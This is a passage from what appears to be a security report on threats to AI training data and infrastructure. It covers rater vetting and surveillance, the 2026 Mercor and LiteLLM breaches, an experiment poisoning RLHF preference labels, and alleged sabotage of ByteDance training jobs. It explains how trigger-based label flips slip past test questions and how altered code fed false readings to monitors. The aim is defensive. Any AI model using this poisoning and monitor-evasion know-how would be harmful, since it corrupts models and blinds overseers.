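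The guarantee also applies only to log-linear models. For a full language model, the developer would have to keep recalculating the scores during training. Yang and colleagues tried this on a neural network with only eight hidden units. With 30% of the labels flipped, the divergence was 0.141 with the penalty alone, 0.115 with trimming added, and 0.106 with the scores also recalculated every 500 steps. Trimming without the penalty was again worse than no defence.

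Neither Yang and colleagues nor Ni and Lai trained a model that writes text. Shi and colleagues used only small language models as reward models, and their cleaning tests involved no attacker. None of the three groups tested its defence on a large language model against an attacker who knew how the defence worked.

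## Vetting and monitoring raters: Scale AI's Outlier platform

Training methods that tolerate false labels work only if not too many labels are false. Data companies try to limit false labels by checking who their raters are and how they work. Outlier, one of the largest rating platforms, belongs to Scale AI and pays freelancers by the task to write prompts, rank answers and correct a model's work. More than 900,000 people work there, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, an announcement by noyb, a privacy group in Vienna.

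The checks are mainly useful against people who cheat for money and much weaker against a saboteur, who may do excellent work on all but a few tasks.

### Checking who the rater is

Outlier used to ask for proof of identity only "in certain instances", according to its *Privacy Policy* (2023), as updated in July 2024. Under Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company may collect selfies, images of government ID and measurements of a worker's face, at sign-up and at regular intervals afterwards. An outside company, Persona, helps with the identity checks. Scale AI may keep the face data for up to two years after someone last uses the platform.

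Mercor also uses Persona and requires a government ID and a short selfie video. Mercor's *ID Verification* says contractors usually repeat the check whenever they accept a new offer, but its *Complete ID Verification* says they usually do it only once. Mercor runs background checks that cover criminal history, and it may automatically revoke the contract of anyone who fails.

These checks make it harder to run many accounts or to return after a ban. But a saboteur with a genuine passport and no criminal record would pass, and so would most people a state might recruit.

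The person who passes the check may not be the one who does the work. Outlier pays according to the worker's country, so accounts from rich countries are valuable. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people buy, sell and rent them. Outlier looks for VPNs, which hide a user's location, but the sellers use residential proxies, which make the traffic appear to come from an ordinary home in the account's country.

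AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as a Spanish resident and met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account in the resident's name. He said he obtained ten false accounts a day. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID, so they don't know whether the account would have passed. When they tried to buy a finished account, the seller took $100, demanded $50 more and never handed it over.

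The market for renting accounts looked more real. The reporters advertised for someone to work on an Outlier account in return for 40% of its earnings, and spoke to six people from Kenya. One showed them a Canadian account and said he had worked on it the week before for half the pay. Another sent images of his work on an Italian account, including the proxy's address.

A third man, who said he managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for fraud and that he couldn't work out how it had caught them. If his figure is right, he had more than the roughly 25 accounts needed to repeat the Zurich attack on a reward model in a project with 5,000 raters, though his accounts may have been spread over many projects. Outsiders can't tell how many other rented accounts Outlier misses.

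When AlgorithmWatch asked whether Outlier could be certain who was doing the work, a spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that the company also uses fraud detection and "real-time behavioral signals". Repeated face checks should make renting an account harder, because the owner has to be available for each one. But an owner who earns half the pay without doing the tasks has a good reason to cooperate.

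Identity checks also create a risk for honest workers, who can't replace stolen face data the way they can change a stolen password. Intruders reportedly took contractors' identity documents in the 2026 breach at Mercor. Some identity checking still seems justified, because other defences depend on each account belonging to a different person. Keeping the face data for two years after a worker leaves is harder to justify. It may help catch banned workers who return, but it also leaves more data to steal.

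### Watching people work

Outlier takes screenshots about once a minute on some projects, and sometimes records video. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the company's notice of August 19, 2026. The screenshots can include private messages and other browser tabs. Scale AI normally deletes them after seven days and may keep video for 90. Its software can suspend an account or withhold pay, in severe cases because of a single screenshot. Workers may refuse the monitoring, but then they can't do paid work on projects that require it.

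Mercor uses the program Insightful to record working time to the second. According to Dzieza's feature in 凤凰网, the company may deduct time that the software classes as unproductive, and workers who don't type for several minutes get a message asking whether they are still working. A television writer named Chris switched Insightful off while he read the instructions, to seem faster. When he ran over the time limit, he stopped the clock and finished the task unpaid. A security team looking for unusual behaviour in such records would be comparing suspects with workers who had also falsified their hours, but without malicious intent.

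Screen monitoring can catch a worker who copies answers from a chatbot, unless the chatbot is on a phone beside the computer. It can't show whether a preference is sincere, because a dishonest rater and a mistaken one click on the worse answer in the same way. It also wouldn't help much with a later investigation, because Outlier would normally have deleted the screenshots long before a developer finished training a model and noticed something odd. A permanent record of which account supplied each label would be more useful to an investigator, and keeping one doesn't require screenshots.

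Close monitoring combined with tight deadlines can even encourage fraud, as it seems to have done with the Mercor contractor who secretly used ChatGPT.

### The privacy complaints against Scale AI

On October 27, 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, each on behalf of an individual Outlier worker. It filed one each with the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands, and two with Austria's. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead. The four regulators could therefore reach different conclusions.

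The first allegation is that other companies' software tracks people while they work. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the Dutch complaint includes a recording of one worker's network traffic from May 22, 2026, which shows connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google, Fullstory and several other companies. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing.

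The complaints mention up to 19 trackers, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). DiPLab, a research group that worked with noyb, found that the data could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session.

noyb also alleges that Outlier makes workers repeat Persona's face checks without explanation, in breach of EU rules on biometric data, and that four workers asked for copies of their personal data and got no answer.

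Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" on October 28. It said it discloses its practices, contributors consent to them, and it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It also said workers switch on the screen-recording tool themselves. noyb wants the regulators to investigate and consider fines. No regulator had ruled by early November, according to Popular AI.

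Scale AI's argument about consent doesn't match its own notice on screen monitoring, which, as Popular AI points out, cites the company's "legitimate interests", not consent, as the legal basis. That basis requires weighing the company's needs against workers' rights, so how much security the monitoring provides matters legally.

Session recordings could have some security value, for example by showing that a worker pasted in a long answer or that two people with different typing habits share an account, but sending data to advertising networks has none. Rijo quotes noyb's lawyer Lisa Steinfeld Leiser: "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Developers who insist on code names for their projects might share this concern. Trackers can also give attackers a way in, because they often run as another company's code inside the page. Someone who took over that code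 might be able to read ratings or change them before the worker submits them.

### Test questions

A data company can also check the labels themselves, commonly by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows and counting each rater's mistakes. Suppose a rater reverses their honest choice on a random 5% of items and otherwise makes no mistakes. If the company includes 50 test questions, the rater's chance of getting them all right is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the company catches at least one false answer about 92% of the time.

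Honest raters make mistakes too. If they each get 10% of the questions wrong, more than 99% of them will make at least one mistake in 50 questions, so the company can't ban them all. It has to look for raters who make more mistakes than usual.

| Rater | Expected mistakes in 50 questions | Expected mistakes in 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, wrong 10% of the time | 5 | 50 |
| Also reverses a random 5% of choices | 7 | 70 |
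| Also reverses choices when a secret trigger appears | 5 | 50 |

With 50 test questions, an honest rater's score typically varies by about two mistakes through luck alone, so seven mistakes wouldn't stand out. With 500, it varies by about seven, so 70 mistakes would look suspicious. But many raters never do enough work to answer 500 test questions, and at a dollar per label, even 50 questions for each of 5,000 raters would cost $250,000.

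Adding more questions would not help catch the rater in the last row, because none of the questions contains the trigger. A company could include it only if it already knew the trigger. In the Zurich attack, the malicious rater also wrote the poisoned prompts, so the company would have no answer key for them.

Test questions are more useful when the trigger is an ordinary subject. If 2% of the questions concern that subject, a set of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one, although one wrong answer would still prove little.

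### Asking several people to rate the same answers

Another approach is to have three people rate each item and accept the majority's choice. If 5% of raters collude and the company assigns the work at random, the chance that at least two of the three are colluders is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7%. With five raters per item, it falls to about 0.1%. This also works against secret triggers. If the colluders win on 0.7% of the prompts that contain the trigger, honest majorities decide the other 99.3%, and the reward model learns to ignore it.

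The protection is weaker if the person who wrote the prompt is also one of the three raters. An attacker then needs only one accomplice among the other two, and will have one about 10% of the time. A developer can avoid this by having different people write the prompts and do the ranking.

The calculation also fails if colluders can choose their work. In one Mercor project, managers announced new tasks on Slack and workers rushed to claim them, according to 凤凰网. If colluders claimed tasks quickly enough to make up 20% of the raters on a batch, they would have a majority on about 10% of its items.

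Rented accounts cause a similar problem, because one person may be using three of them. Raters in an honest majority can also be less independent than they seem. If three strangers ask the same chatbot which answer is better, the company pays for three ratings that all reflect the chatbot's opinion.

Companies can use duplicate ratings to calculate how often raters agree. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

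kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two honest raters agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by guessing. Their kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If one then reverses a random 5% of their choices, agreement falls to 77% and kappa to 0.54. A tired or slightly careless rater could cause the same drop.

It may be more effective to look for groups of raters who repeatedly make the same unusual choices. But 5,000 raters form about 12.5 million pairs, so some pairs will match by coincidence, and others will match because they share a sincere minority opinion. A match therefore justifies reviewing the disputed items but not automatically banning the raters.

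Duplicate ratings require nothing from workers beyond the labels they already supply. The developer bears most of the cost, since three ratings per item cost about three times as much as one. A company worried about sabotage would probably do better to pay for more duplicate ratings than to collect more screenshots.

### Documented fraud and the absence of confirmed sabotage

Fraud for pay is well documented and isn't limited to the trade in accounts. According to internal Scale AI documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.* and described by Futurism, contractors filled a project to train Google's AI systems with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, false information and text written by GPT. Many of the spammers still got paid, although the project was supposed to employ experts. Checks that let gibberish through would probably also have missed a few plausible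 false labels. Outlier seems to have become stricter since then, and one worker told AlgorithmWatch that it was banning significantly more people.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a paid rater deliberately trying to corrupt a language model. This is some evidence that crude sabotage is uncommon, because hundreds of thousands of people do this work, many are unhappy with it, and journalists have obtained their stories and internal documents.

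The lack of publicly reported attacks is much weaker evidence about careful attacks. A saboteur who did good work and falsified only a few labels would be hard to detect. Contracts forbid workers to discuss their projects, and a data company that found an attack would have a commercial reason not to disclose it. If each attack had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 35% chance that none of the first ten did.

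A company that bans someone for poor work also has little reason to find out why the work was poor, so it could ban a saboteur and record the case as spam.

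## A breach at a data supplier: Mercor, 2026

Checking raters doesn't help if an intruder gets into the data company's systems, which hold everyone's work. In late March 2026, intruders broke into Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. They got in through two pieces of third-party open-source software.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

By March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Trivy ran automatically in the build system that tests and publishes new versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models from many companies.

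In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three weaknesses. The build system downloaded Trivy without specifying a version, so it picked up the malicious one. All the build steps shared one environment. That environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases, which Trivy could read and pass to the attackers.

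The attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious releases of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers download packages, without changing LiteLLM's source code. The first, version 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC on March 24, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The second, 1.82.8, followed at 10:52, according to FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the attack to PyPI. PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes.

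Both releases searched the victim's computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a website with a name similar to LiteLLM's. The second release did this whenever Python started, even for a program that didn't use LiteLLM. Forty minutes was long enough to reach many victims because programmers and automated systems download the package almost 95 million times a month, according to PyPI Stats figures cited by TechInformed. At that rate, there would be nearly 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many would have been of an older version.

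Mercor was one of the victims. The intruders reportedly entered its network with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service for private network connections (Hartman, 2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*). The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed responsibility for the data theft. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, but the security company Flare judges with moderate confidence that TeamPCP supplies other criminals, including Lapsus$, with access to its victims (*Supply Chain Ransomware*).

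The malicious releases almost certainly came out on March 24, since LiteLLM and FutureSearch both give that date and precise times. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) puts them on March 27, which may be a confusion with Telnyx, another package whose compromise became public that day.

The date of the intrusion at Mercor is less certain. One lawsuit alleges that it happened on or about March 24, according to the law firm Hausfeld's page *Mercor Data Breach*. ClaimDepot reports that someone offered the data for sale on Telegram on March 30, so the theft probably took place between those two dates. Mercor confirmed the incident on March 31. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* gives April 1 but credits TechCrunch with reporting the confirmation first.

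### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

At first, Mercor said only that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, that it had contained the incident, and that outside experts were investigating. It did not answer specific questions about Lapsus$ for *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). On June 25, Mercor told contractors in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the investigation was complete and that the incident had affected their personal information, and offered them free credit monitoring.

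Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of data, made up of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest the group had some genuine data but don't show how much.

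The four-terabyte figure looks better supported than it is because it has been repeated. The Next Web attributes the breakdown of that figure to court filings and the hackers, while the complaint that Hausfeld describes cites public reporting. Nolan described the theft of customers' datasets and project details as unconfirmed.

Mercor's customers responded to the breach in different ways. Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely and made no public comment. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects running. Google was reportedly assessing the breach. The Next Web also mentions an investigation at Anthropic, which had not commented publicly on its exposure.

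By July, Mercor was telling investors it could raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value in October 2025. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, under a headline about a breach that lost Mercor its business with Meta. Most of Mercor's largest customers evidently thought leaving would be worse for them than staying.

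Contractors began suing Mercor on April 1, arguing in the first complaints that it had failed to protect their data. In one of these complaints, the plaintiffs alleged that more than 40,000 people had been exposed. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven proposed class actions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The data allegedly exposed included facial data and screenshots of workers' computers, which data companies collect partly to catch dishonest raters. A suit in Texas also named LiteLLM's maker as a defendant, according to Compliance Hub.

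Hartman (2026) reports in the next update of *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* that by early April, Google's security company Mandiant knew of more than 1,000 business software environments affected by the campaign. In August, Australian police charged two Perth men alleged to be members of TeamPCP. Investigators estimate that over the whole campaign, the attackers compromised more than 1,000 organisations, exposed more than 500,000 credentials and stole at least 300 gigabytes of data, according to Martin (2026) in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*.

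The last figure is much smaller than the four terabytes Lapsus$ claimed to have taken from Mercor alone, but it doesn't disprove the claim because it is only a minimum. That minimum is low, since attackers took 340 gigabytes from the European Commission in the same campaign.

### How stolen instructions could help a saboteur

There appears to be no public report that the intruders altered any training data. Lapsus$ wanted money, which it could get by selling copies. But the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody changed anything, because a saboteur, unlike an extortionist, would keep quiet about changing a label. The malware also collected database passwords, which often let whoever holds them change data as well as copy it.

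Even if the intruders only copied files, the files could help someone corrupt a later training run. The Next Web reports that the breach may have exposed developers' labelling protocols and the criteria they use to select data. Labelling protocols define what counts as a good answer, so a saboteur who had read them could write false labels with plausible explanations. Selection criteria determine which labels a developer discards, so the saboteur could avoid writing labels likely to be discarded.

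A stolen set of test questions would be even more useful to an attacker. A malicious rater who knew the questions could answer them honestly and give false labels only on the real work.

Project records would also remove some of the secrecy that protects developers. Mercor's projects can use Slack, Airtable and Notion, according to TechInformed. Messages in such tools could reveal which customer is behind a project's code name. An attacker could then use a list of contractors and their identity documents to find people to bribe or impersonate.

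The attacks on DPO were much more efficient when the attacker chose which labels to flip, and copies of the preference pairs would help an attacker make that choice. A thief can't change pairs that the developer already has, but if the developer later ordered more data of the same kind, the thief would know which comparisons to look for.

Halborn, a security company, reports that the data stolen from Mercor revealed how Anthropic names its tools, and that unauthorised users worked out from this how to reach Mythos, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. If that is right, even mundane project details were enough to get outsiders into a developer's systems. The intruders used a finished model, however, and did not interfere with its training.

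### What a compromised supplier could change

An intruder who can edit a supplier's records can corrupt the data without any malicious raters. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) tested a similar attack at the next stage, when a developer gives its preference pairs to a platform that handles the training. The platform could be malicious from the start, or an attacker could have altered an honest one.

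In the experiment, the developer wants a model to produce less hate speech. The platform uses a small classifier to find preference pairs that contain hate speech, and swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some or all of them. It then trains a reward model and uses PPO to train the language model, as requested. If the classifier finds nothing relevant, the platform leaves the labels unchanged, so most customers would never see a problem.

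The researchers used 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's public data. The classifier marked 25% of these pairs as containing hate speech. The table shows how often two small reward models ranked test pairs correctly.

| Hate-speech pairs flipped | Approximate number | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 387 | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 774 | 62.7% | 66.0% |
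| 75% | 1,161 | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 1,548 | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Flipping every hate-speech label lowered DistilBERT's accuracy by less than 7 percentage points and GPT-2's by about 3. These small drops could hide a severe change on one subject. Suppose a quarter of the test pairs also involve hate speech, and a clean model ranks 66% of them correctly. A model that reversed all those rankings would get 34% right, but its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.25 × (66 − 34) = 8 points. A developer who looked only at the overall score might attribute the drop to noisy data.

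In Entezami and Naseh's tests, the poisoned reward models generally gave higher rewards than the clean ones to text related to the targeted subjects. The researchers then trained three versions of GPT-2, with 117 million to 762 million parameters, and used a clean reward model to score their answers. Flipping even 25% of the hate-speech labels noticeably changed the scores, mostly lowering them, but the pattern wasn't the same in every model. After the full attack, the largest model's answers scored close to zero, which the researchers interpret as lower quality.

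The experiment shows that the attack can work but gives little evidence of how harmful it would be. Entezami and Naseh didn't report how often the finished models wrote hateful text, and the reward model that scored them was right only about two-thirds of the time. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so they were tiny compared with those Mercor's customers train.

Someone with write access to a data company's systems could do the same thing before delivery, and the usual checks on raters would not help much. The raters would be honest, so they would still pass test questions. Having three people rate each answer would not help if the intruder changed all three ratings. The number of flips needed would also be less of an obstacle, since an intruder could change 5% of the labels with a short script.

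### A second supplier: Fireworks AI

In October 2026, a breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, exposed customers' data in a similar way. The details are allegations from a lawsuit that a former Uber driver filed on November 17. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that Fireworks reported on October 6 that it had found unauthorised use of its internal credentials. The intruder allegedly accessed images of Uber drivers' licences, and API keys and tokens linked to some customers' accounts.

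An API key lets one program use another company's service, so a stolen one may give the intruder access to systems that the supplier doesn't run. Customers have to replace every key that a breached supplier held, even if they find no sign of an attack on their own systems. The complaint, as Bot Mutiny describes it, is about stolen data and doesn't mention any change to a model or its training.

### Breaking the chain

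The simplest protection against the March attack was to pin package versions, which means naming the exact version to install instead of accepting the newest. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to a verified copy, its build system would not have run the malicious one. If Mercor had pinned LiteLLM to 1.82.6 or earlier, it would have avoided the malicious releases. LiteLLM's own Docker image, a package containing the program and everything it needs to run, was not affected because it used pinned versions.

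A pinned package still needs occasional upgrades, and the new version could be malicious. Dholakia and Jaff therefore plan to wait for a set period before adopting new versions. Even a one-day wait would have avoided the March releases, but waiting also delays security fixes.

Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use any that the malware finds. According to Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, a LiteLLM employee accidentally published a key on May 27. The company noticed and removed the file but left the key active, which led to a second attack in October. An attacker used the key on October 10 and, on October 21, published a malicious release that stayed on PyPI for about two hours.

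Users downloaded that release about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud keys. A key that expired after an hour would have been useless by then, unless the malware was still running and had stolen its replacement. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

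Separating projects limits what an intruder can reach with one stolen login. After March, LiteLLM began moving its security scans and its publishing into different environments so that a malicious scanner could no longer read the publishing passwords. A data company could give each customer's project its own storage and logins. This would not have kept the intruders out of Mercor, but it could have protected some of the source code, user records and identity documents that, according to Lapsus$, they took in one theft.

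None of these measures shows whether someone has changed a label. A data company could make such changes detectable by signing its deliveries. It would compute a short fingerprint of each batch and sign the fingerprint with a secret key. The developer would then use the matching public key to check that the batch had not changed since it was signed. Signing each label as the rater submits it would be safer, because an intruder could otherwise edit the records before the company signed the batch. Signatures don't prevent theft or show whether the rater was honest.

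They also fail if the attacker can use the signing system, as happened in the October attack on LiteLLM. The attacker sent the malicious version through the official release process, using one engineer's stolen login to start the release and another's to approve it. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office, but it had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster. According to Wang, the attacker had also stolen an owner's login and could have used it to switch the rule off anyway. A data company that signs its deliveries would therefore need to keep the signing key on a separate system, with an approval rule that nobody can remove using a stolen login.

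## An insider who disrupted training: ByteDance, 2024

Unlike the attackers who published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an employee doesn't need to steal a login. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, says an intern used his access to disrupt a research team's training jobs in June and July 2024. The intern now admits to a small part of this, while former colleagues allege much more.

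### The company's case and the ruling

ByteDance accused the intern in a notice to all staff on November 5, 2024, which 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) quotes. According to the notice, he was unhappy with how his team's resources were allocated, so he wrote and altered code to attack a research project's training jobs. ByteDance had dismissed him in August. It also reported him to his university and to two Chinese industry bodies that deal with fraud and ethics, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*.

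In late November, a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted ByteDance's lawsuit. The company asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Mo and Goh reported for Reuters that Chinese companies rarely sue interns, especially for so much.

The court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan, or about $69,000, for breach of contract. It rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). The intern says the sum equals his three years of pay plus the company's legal costs, while some reports say he must give up his pay as well. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

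The award implies that the intern broke his agreement with the company. But the judgment was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders can't tell which acts the court considered proven.

ByteDance's lawsuit is civil, but in a separate criminal case, a Beijing court sentenced an engineer at another company's AI drama department to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes the case as the city's first criminal case about sabotage of an AI model. The engineer also had to pay the employer about 204,000 yuan, less than half of what the ByteDance intern owes.

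### The rumour of 8,000 processors

The public first heard of the ByteDance case on October 18, 2024, when rumours spread in several WeChat groups that malicious code had reached more than 8,000 chips and that losses might exceed tens of millions of dollars, according to ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*. The next day, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern but called these figures "seriously exaggerated". It said its commercial projects, online business and large models were unaffected.

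*The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) attributes a $10 million figure to social media posts, but its headline states the figure as fact.

The lawsuit gives a better idea of the scale, because ByteDance had a reason to play down the damage in public but to claim as much as it could prove in court. It asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), far less than the rumoured amount. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the claim was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1.1 million would pay for 550,000 GPU-hours, or 800 GPUs for about four weeks. Leaving 8,000 GPUs idle for two months would cost about $23 million at the same rate.

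The confirmed harm is smaller still. The intern accepts that he disrupted a colleague's experiments and wasted other people's time, but there is no public finding on how many GPU-hours the team lost.

### Three versions of events

In 2024, the intern repeatedly denied responsibility and said another intern had attacked the jobs, according to ByteDance insiders cited in Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*. In a podcast released on October 12, 2026, he denied ever blaming anyone else but admitted to interfering with one colleague's jobs. He said the colleague had been taking other people's computing power and shutting down their programs, and that the team had complained to its leader without result.

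Less than 13 hours later, former colleagues published a long statement that contradicted him, according to 虎嗅's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026). The table draws on 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), which compares the three accounts.

| | ByteDance's notice | The intern in 2026 | Former colleagues in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About five times in about ten days | March to July 2024 |
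| Target | A research project | One colleague's jobs | An image project and a video project |
| Method | Writing and altering code | A program, written with GPT's help, that stopped or froze jobs | Altering model files and shared software, and stopping jobs |
| Motive | Anger about resource allocation | Defending quieter colleagues | Competition for computing power |

Five people signed the colleagues' statement. 凤凰网科技 checked three of the named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on the video project's paper, so they were well placed to know what happened. They also say they were victims of the sabotage, and no court is known to have confirmed their more detailed allegations. The intern had not publicly responded to the technical claims by mid-October.

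### Why sabotage looked like bad luck

Large training jobs often fail for reasons other than sabotage. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, the job had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to figures cited by 虎嗅. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 800 would have an interruption every 2.6 days.

The former colleagues say that training for the video project, Goku, at first broke down every day or two, which would not have seemed very strange. If a saboteur doubled the normal failure rate on a cluster of 800 GPUs, the team would see about 11 failures in two weeks instead of 5. Chance alone would produce 11 or more about 2% of the time, so the team might suspect a problem by then, but new software or a bad batch of machines would seem a more likely cause than a colleague.

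Later, Goku could barely run for two or three hours at a time. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the jobs around the clock. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which relies mainly on the colleagues' statement, describes cases in which one machine produced wildly wrong numbers while 99 others ran normally. When engineers removed that machine and tested it alone, it worked.

According to the statement, the monitoring data also misled the team because the altered code reported normal values while the training went wrong. A monitor inside the training program can display only what the program sends it, so someone who changes the program can also change the readings.

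The first alleged attack, in March, also avoided the usual checks. An image project called LlamaGen used a ready-made model to process text. The colleagues allege that the intern added random noise to that model's weights, then rescaled them so their overall size looked normal. LlamaGen's lead researcher spent weeks checking settings and storage before downloading a fresh copy of the model, which solved the problem, although nobody found out why at the time.

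The colleagues also say that the intern was in the group chat for tracing the faults and attended the meetings about them. If so, he knew what they planned to check next. They allege that he changed his code to avoid detection.

On July 30, a team member examining one of the machines found changes in its copy of PyTorch, in the code that distributes training data. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and the intern had logged in to the machine. When the team leader questioned the intern, he said he had wanted to study the code, and the team dropped the matter for the day. The next day, another colleague found suspicious scripts in the intern's personal folder, and the team compared them with the faults of the previous months.

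If the colleagues' dates are right, the sabotage went undetected for more than four months, but the team identified a suspect within about a day of finding the first altered file. The search was difficult because the team was looking for a hardware fault or an honest mistake in the code.

An attacker who wanted to plant a backdoor could be even harder to find. The ByteDance team investigated because jobs were failing, but someone planting a backdoor would want training to finish normally.

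### What protection would cost researchers

The simplest control is to limit access. Each researcher could log in only to their own project's machines, and only a small operations team could change the installed software. This would have blocked much of what the former colleagues describe, including the changes to PyTorch on someone else's machine. But researchers often help colleagues with faulty jobs or borrow idle GPUs, and they would have to wait for permission each time. A developer can reduce the delay by quickly granting access that expires after a few hours. Limiting access doesn't stop someone from sabotaging their own project, though.

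A developer can also require a second person to review every change to shared code. The colleagues' statement includes a purported record of the March change in ByteDance's internal code repository. A reviewer who saw code that added noise to a model's weights would probably have asked what it was for.

If 20 researchers each make five changes a day and a review takes ten minutes, reviewing every change would take almost 17 hours a day, about the work of two full-time employees. Tired reviewers may also approve changes without reading them carefully. It makes more sense to require review only for shared code and large runs, and let researchers try small ideas freely on separate machines.

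Review is of little use if people can bypass the repository, as the intern allegedly did when he edited installed files. A developer can prevent this by protecting the training configuration, the record of the code, data, settings and software versions for a run. Before a job starts, the scheduler would compute a fingerprint of each file and block the job if any fingerprint didn't match the approved one. This would work even if the saboteur had restored the files' original modification dates, as the former colleagues allege, because a fingerprint depends on a file's contents. The check would also have shown that LlamaGen's text model differed from the published copy.

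Fingerprints take little compute, but researchers often adjust settings during a run, and each adjustment would need a new approval. The check also has to run on a system that researchers can't change, and it could still miss code that someone alters after the job starts.

Logs help an investigator find out who made a change, as the login records did at ByteDance. They are more reliable if each machine immediately sends its records to a separate system where users can't edit or delete them. But a login record shows only that someone logged in, and the intern had an innocent explanation for that. Recording commands and file changes would have made the explanation easier to check. Detailed logs take away some of researchers' privacy, use storage, and are of little use if nobody reads them.

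Comparison runs can show whether a fault comes from the model or from the machines. A team runs the same short job twice with the same data and settings, once on the suspect cluster and once on separate machines with freshly installed software. If the results differ by more than normal rounding errors, something in the suspect cluster needs investigation. Repeating 1% of a run adds about 1% to the computing time. The comparison may need many machines, since the faulty ones at ByteDance reportedly worked when tested alone. A developer can also audit a run afterwards by repeating parts of it.

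When a team can't explain repeated failures, it would also be sensible to have a few people from outside the project investigate privately. This might be slower, because the people who know the code best would not see all the evidence. It could also damage trust, especially if the cause turned out to be accidental, such as a faulty cable.

Limited access and automatic fingerprint checks probably suit most research teams best, because they interrupt normal work less than reviewing every change. A developer training a major model has more reason to use all these controls. The security levels proposed by RAND, an American research institute, also cover insiders.

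Controls on training code don't protect against every kind of insider. An OpenAI engineer was arrested on October 9, 2026 over a recording device allegedly hidden in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The allegation is about stealing secrets rather than changing what a model learns, and code review would not find a hidden microphone.

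## Intrusions into training clusters and model hosts: Ray and Hugging Face

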